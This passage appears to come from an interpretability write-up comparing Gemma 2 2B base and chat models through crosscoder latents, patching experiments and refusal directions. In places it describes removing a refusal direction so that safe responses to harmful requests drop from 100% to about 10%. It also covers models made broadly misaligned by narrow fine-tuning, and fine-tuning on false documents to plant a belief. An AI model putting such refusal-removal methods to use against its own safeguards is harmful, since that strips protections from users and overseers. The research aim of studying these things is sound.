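About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. In an earlier version of the paper, 67% have at least a third of their activations there. These shares are high for a few markers with no content of their own. A natural explanation is that the template tokens after a request are the last ones the model processes before it answers, so they are a convenient place to store conclusions about the request.

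Another, less interesting explanation is that only the chat model was trained on the template. The template often breaks the base model, as the earlier replication found. If the base model's activations on these tokens are mostly noise, almost anything the chat model represents there will look chat-specific. The base model could represent the same concept in ordinary text but not on unfamiliar template tokens.

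How seriously we should take this depends on the latent. The following table gives the share of activity on template tokens for all 15, together with the reconstruction ratio from the latent scaling test. A rank of 1 means the lowest ratio among the 134 chat-only latents, and so the least sign of the latent in the base model's reconstruction. (The paper's own summary table swaps the descriptions of 24613 and 20384. The descriptions here follow their activations on the test prompts.)

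| Latent | Meaning | Share on template tokens | Reconstruction ratio | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38009 | The model has refused | 97% | 0.06 | 7 |
| 4622 | Request for detail | 93% | 0.08 | 10 |
| 50586 | Jokes | 68% | 0.28 | 97 |
| 54087 | Rewriting | 59% | 0.14 | 29 |
| 24613 | Harmful content | 54% | 0.18 | 40 |
| 10925 | Summaries | 50% | 0.20 | 51 |
| 7736 | Sensitive content | 48% | 0.15 | 33 |
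| 62019 | False information | 48% | 0.22 | 65 |
| 69447 | Length of answer | 40% | 0.26 | 89 |
| 6583 | Limits of knowledge | 39% | 0.25 | 79 |
| 20384 | Stereotypes | 32% | 0.25 | 82 |
| 2138 | Personal questions | 28% | 0.43 | 131 |
| 70149 | Harmful instructions | 27% | 0.22 | 63 |
| 58070 | Missing information | 25% | 0.38 | 125 |
| 14350 | False information | 16% | 0.33 | 115 |

The objection is strong for 38009 and 4622, which are rarely active anywhere else, but much weaker for 14350 and 70149, which have 84% and 73% of their activity on other tokens. The activity of both also depends on the content of the message. The template is identical whether the user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas or in Paris, so a latent that only reflected trouble with the template should be active in both cases.

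This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the template also comes before the user's message. A base model may process words less well after an unfamiliar marker than in normal text. Comparing the two models on the same conversations with plain labels such as "User:" would help settle this. The earlier replication used such labels, but the L1 penalty makes its chat-only latents hard to trust.

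The table also shows that the latents with the least activity on template tokens tend to have the highest reconstruction ratios (the rank correlation is about −0.74). That number is rough because it comes from only 15 hand-picked latents, but the paper describes the same tendency among the chat-only latents as a whole, where most of those with low ratios are active mainly on template tokens. So the latents least open to the template objection are often the ones whose absence from the base model is least certain. Latent 70149 is the best exception, with a low share of its activity on template tokens and a ratio near the middle of the group.

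The latents for false information and personal questions are among the doubtful cases. Latent 14350 ranks 115th of 134 and latent 2138 ranks 131st. Latent 2138 has a ratio of 0.43, not far below the cutoff of 0.5, which means its direction is 43% as strong in the base model's reconstruction as in the chat model's.

That ratio may mean that the base model has a related concept, such as questions about feelings, which would fit the activation of 15.7 on the question about people in general. Or it may reflect only the usual overlap in direction with latents unrelated to personal questions.

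A plain duplicate is less likely. The error ratios of all 15 latents lie between −0.10 and 0.03, so the base model's reconstruction error contains almost nothing of them. Minder and colleagues also searched the latents with a relative norm difference below 0.6, which include the shared and base-only groups, for any that point in nearly the same direction as a chat-only latent. They found none in the BatchTopK crosscoder. If the base model does represent personal questions in the direction of 2138, it probably does so through several latents that each partly overlap with it.

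## How much of chat behaviour the latents explain, and whether they are new

Steering two latents showed that they can affect an answer. To measure how much of the overall difference between the base and chat models the latents explain, Minder and colleagues ran a patching experiment. They replaced the chat model's activations partway through the computation and checked how far its predictions moved.

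### The patching experiment

Both models read the same conversation up to layer 13. For each token, the researchers take the base model's activation, add the chat model's version of a chosen set of latents, and pass the result to the remaining layers of the chat model:

patched activation = base activation + Σ f v

where the sum runs over the chosen latents, f is a latent's strength on that token and v is its chat decoder vector. The patched model gives each possible next token t a probability p(t), and the real chat model gives it q(t). The KL divergence between the two is

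KL = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

The gap is zero if the predictions are identical and grows the more they differ. Patching in the base activation with no latents added gives the full gap, and adding each set of latents closes some share of it.

The researchers used 512 conversations, with requests from a public dataset and answers from Gemma's chat model. The gap over tokens 2 to 10 of the answer was more than three times the average over whole answers. This makes sense because once an answer has begun with "I cannot provide", even a base model can guess the rest.

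Using every latent closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over those nine tokens. For this test, the researchers also removed the base model's version of each latent. They then split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference in half. Over the nine tokens, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%.

The 50% is the combined effect of all 1,588 latents in the better half. Only 134 of them (8%) are chat-only. These are all the chat-only latents among the 3,176, and the paper gives no separate figure for their effect.

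The comparison does support the correction to the method. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking by relative norm difference failed, because the half it ranked as less chat-specific did slightly better over the nine tokens. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the better half almost matched its BatchTopK counterpart.

The percentages also depend on how much of the chat model the experiment already includes. f is computed from both models' activations, so the patch already contains information from the chat model. The layers after layer 13 also belong to the chat model, so the gap doesn't include changes that chat training made there.

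Those later changes affect what the model says about itself. Dumas and colleagues replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's a few at a time and asked the resulting model who had trained it. With half the layers replaced, it followed instructions but said that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It correctly said that it was Gemma, made by Google, only once the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25.

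### Patching only the template tokens

A much simpler patch did about as well as the better half of the latents. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's true activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The remaining KL divergence was 0.507 over the nine tokens and 0.239 over whole answers, equal to or slightly better than with the 1,588 latents. (They leave out the first token of the answer because a template token comes right before it, so this patch would predict it almost perfectly.)

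They conclude that much of the chat behaviour is concentrated in the template tokens. Part of the effect may instead arise because the base model handles the template poorly, since this patch replaces the base activations most likely to be faulty.

### What the crosscoder misses

In June 2025, Dumas and colleagues published a criticism of their own method. The crosscoder reconstructs only part of the difference between the two models' activations, and the rest is error. Patching in either the reconstructed part or the error alone closed about 60% of the gap.

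The two shares can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence needn't fall in proportion to the difference that remains. If it grows with the square of that difference, for example, halving the difference removes three quarters of the divergence. So the 59% doesn't mean the crosscoder has captured 59% of chat behaviour. The crosscoder does better at the start of an answer, where its reconstruction removed far more of the divergence than its error did.

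Dumas and colleagues then trained an SAE directly on the difference, the chat activation minus the base activation. It did much better:

| Dictionary | All latents | Error alone | Only latents with low latent scaling ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% | 10–20% |
| SAE on the difference | 88% | 30% | 40–60% |
| SAE on the difference, 2,304 latents | 82% | | 37–55% |

The last column covers two cutoffs, 0.3 and 0.6, on how strongly a latent appears in the base model compared with the chat model. The 10–20% there is the closest to a direct measure of how much the chat-specific latents explain, and it is fairly low. The larger SAE has many more latents below the cutoffs than the crosscoder, but the version with only 2,304 latents does nearly as well, so dictionary size isn't the main reason.

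A more likely reason is that a crosscoder has to reconstruct two whole activations that are mostly alike, so capturing a small difference between them reduces its loss only slightly. An SAE trained on the difference only has to reconstruct that difference. However, this SAE can't distinguish new concepts from old ones that the chat model uses more strongly, because both produce a difference.

### New concepts or old ones in new contexts

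Minder and colleagues say they cannot tell whether chat training created a concept or put an existing one to a new use. For example, suppose the base model has a direction for danger that is active when it processes news reports about bombs. After chat training, the model also uses this direction when a user asks how to build a bomb. On such requests, only the chat model's activation contains the direction, so the crosscoder can learn a latent for it whose base vector is almost zero.

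Latent scaling would not detect this, because it weights each token by the latent's strength f, and tokens on which the latent is inactive add nothing to the sum. The calculation therefore leaves out the news reports, where the base model does use the direction. A low ratio means only that the base model lacks the direction on the tokens where the latent is active.

But this simple kind of reuse should require the crosscoder to have another latent for the news reports, pointing in nearly the same direction. A search for near-duplicates of the BatchTopK chat-only latents found none. This is modest evidence that the chat-only latents are new, although several partly overlapping latents could also describe the old use.

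### Why SAEs still transfer

The chat-specific latents are compatible with the 2024 finding that SAEs trained on base models usually work on chat models. They make up only 0.18% of the dictionary (134 of 73,728 latents), and many respond mainly to template tokens or to particular kinds of request. The main transfer tests used general text, which contains hardly any of either, so these latents could easily have too little effect on the average reconstruction score to be noticed.

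The best-known of those tests also used other models, and for Gemma 2 2B there was only a short check on web text. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested transfer more thoroughly on Gemma 2 2B and five other pairs of base and chat models. They trained SAEs on the base models with general text. Switching from that text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model raised it by another 2–3%. The change of text therefore had a larger effect than the change of model, but the remaining 2–3% is easily large enough to allow for a few new latents.

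Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mostly changes when existing concepts are active, which they call feature drift. On tokens where the two models' activations differ substantially, they found that the base SAE's reconstruction error on the chat model was 30–70% as large as the difference between the models (both as mean squared errors), and that the sets of active latents overlapped by only 10–50%. These results show that the base dictionary describes part of the change but leaves a good deal undescribed, which could include new concepts.

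Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B has the same ambiguity. They picked the base SAE's latents that respond most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. With 64 latents, the best combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the refusal direction itself. Latents picked by their response in the base model worked much worse, and the two sets of 64 shared only 5 latents.

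The intervention is good evidence that refusal relies partly on directions from the base model's dictionary. But a cosine similarity of 0.51 means the combination accounts for only about a quarter (0.51²) of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could be new or could lie in base latents outside the chosen 64. The SAE's training text may also matter, since Kissane and colleagues found that base SAEs trained on chat data can approximate refusal directions. The small overlap between the two sets of latents is hard to interpret because the researchers used the chat template for one model and a plain line break for the other.

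### Several refusal latents and one refusal direction

Gemma's crosscoder has several latents related to refusal, whereas Arditi and colleagues could control refusal with one direction. These results are compatible if that direction is roughly a weighted sum of several latents. Adding the direction would then trigger refusal without showing which of those latents the model uses for a particular request.

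*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gives some support for this. The researchers computed a refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as human. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular.

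Steering with any of these 11 directions made the model refuse about equally often, on at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. The wording of the refusals differed, with the direction for humanising questions making the model stress that it isn't human and the one for incomplete questions making it say briefly that it was confused. However, the researchers chose a strength high enough to produce refusals nearly every time, which would hide most differences in frequency. They report a similar pattern at lower strengths, although the directions for incomplete questions and other non-safety categories took effect somewhat more gradually.

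Removing the directions did change how often the model refused. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction for a single category stopped at most 14.1% of refusals in a test covering all the categories, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of categories stopped 81.1%. The paper also reports that removing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 1.8% for that direction in Gemma.

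These categories suggest that refusal in Gemma 2 2B could involve more latents than the five described as refusal latents. Latent 58070 (missing information) resembles the category of incomplete questions, and latent 2138 (personal questions) resembles the category of humanising questions. Nobody has tested whether these two latents cause the corresponding refusals.

Some of the refusal latents may also represent harm, which then leads to refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared chat models' activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token before the answer. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model refused a harmless request or complied with a harmful one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

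The main causal test in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* follows a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering with the harmfulness direction turned "No" into "Certainly". Steering with the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The second result is harder to interpret because "No" is also a word of refusal, and the direction may simply make such words more likely. It does suggest that the refusal direction doesn't make the model judge the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) builds on this separation with a training method that ties the two directions together to make models safer.

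Latent 70149 (harmful instructions) has most of its activity on ordinary tokens, so it may be closer to harmfulness than to refusal. Steering with it led Gemma to decline a cheese recipe, but harmfulness and refusal directions can both cause refusals, so this result doesn't show which one the latent is closer to. Asking the steered model whether the recipe could cause harm would be a better test.

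No published work seems to report the angle between these latents and the refusal direction. It should be easy to measure, because the crosscoder is public and the refusal direction takes only a few hundred prompts to compute. A small angle would be evidence that the latents are not new, since Arditi and colleagues found that base models' activations already align with the refusal direction on harmful requests.

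### Limits of knowledge

The question of whether chat-specific latents are new also applies outside refusals of harmful requests, to latent 6583, which is active when an answer requires information the model doesn't have. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used SAEs trained on the base model to find directions in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Steering the chat model with these directions could make it decline questions about people it knew, or invent facts about people it didn't, so chat training appears to have repurposed an existing signal.

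Latent 6583 detects something a little different, since the model surely recognises gold and the Giants but has no access to today's gold price or yesterday's result. The similar latent in the L1 crosscoder, 57717, is closer to the work on names because it is active on a question about an invented dinosaur supposedly announced that day. About 93% of its activity is on template tokens.

Chat training might therefore have created a new latent from signals already in the base model. The base model would represent that a name is unfamiliar or that a question is about today, and the chat model would combine such signals, before it answers, into a latent for being unable to help. This is a guess, but it shows how a latent could be new and still reuse parts of the base model.

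### Later comparisons of models

Jiralerspong and Bricken found similar latents when they compared chat models from different developers. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, one latent controls refusals based on copyright. Strengthening it made the model cite copyright as a reason to refuse a request for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe, and weakening it stopped copyright refusals. The latent is as specific as Gemma's latent for stereotypes, and the researchers had not been looking for it.

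They stress that when a latent is exclusive to one model, the other model may still have the concept but has no matching direction for it. When they trained their type of crosscoder three times on the same pair of models, a broad latent about the Chinese government's positions appeared every time, but some narrower ones appeared in only two runs. A second training run on Gemma 2 2B might likewise find a somewhat different set of chat-specific latents. In preliminary trials on base models and their fine-tuned versions, they found near-matching latents in the two models, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had reported.

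Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied models with much narrower fine-tuning, such as training on bad medical advice. They added a term to the crosscoder's loss for the difference between the two models' activations, and let only the non-shared latents explain that difference. In models that had become broadly misaligned after such training, they found one latent for harmful behaviour and another for refusal. The refusal latent also worked in the model before this fine-tuning, where adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

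This shows that a crosscoder can flag a latent as changed even when the earlier model already responds to its direction. The result is weak evidence about Gemma's base model, because the earlier models here had mostly been through chat training and so could refuse.

Steering the original model is also a weak test of whether a concept was there before fine-tuning, because a direction can push a model towards an output it would never produce by itself. Kassem and colleagues fine-tuned a model on false documents about baking, and steering with the resulting latent made the original model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim without steering, so it presumably didn't already hold the belief. It is more informative to remove the direction from the base model and check whether anything changes, as Kissane and colleagues did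 for refusal. Nobody appears to have done this with the chat-specific latents of Gemma 2 2B.
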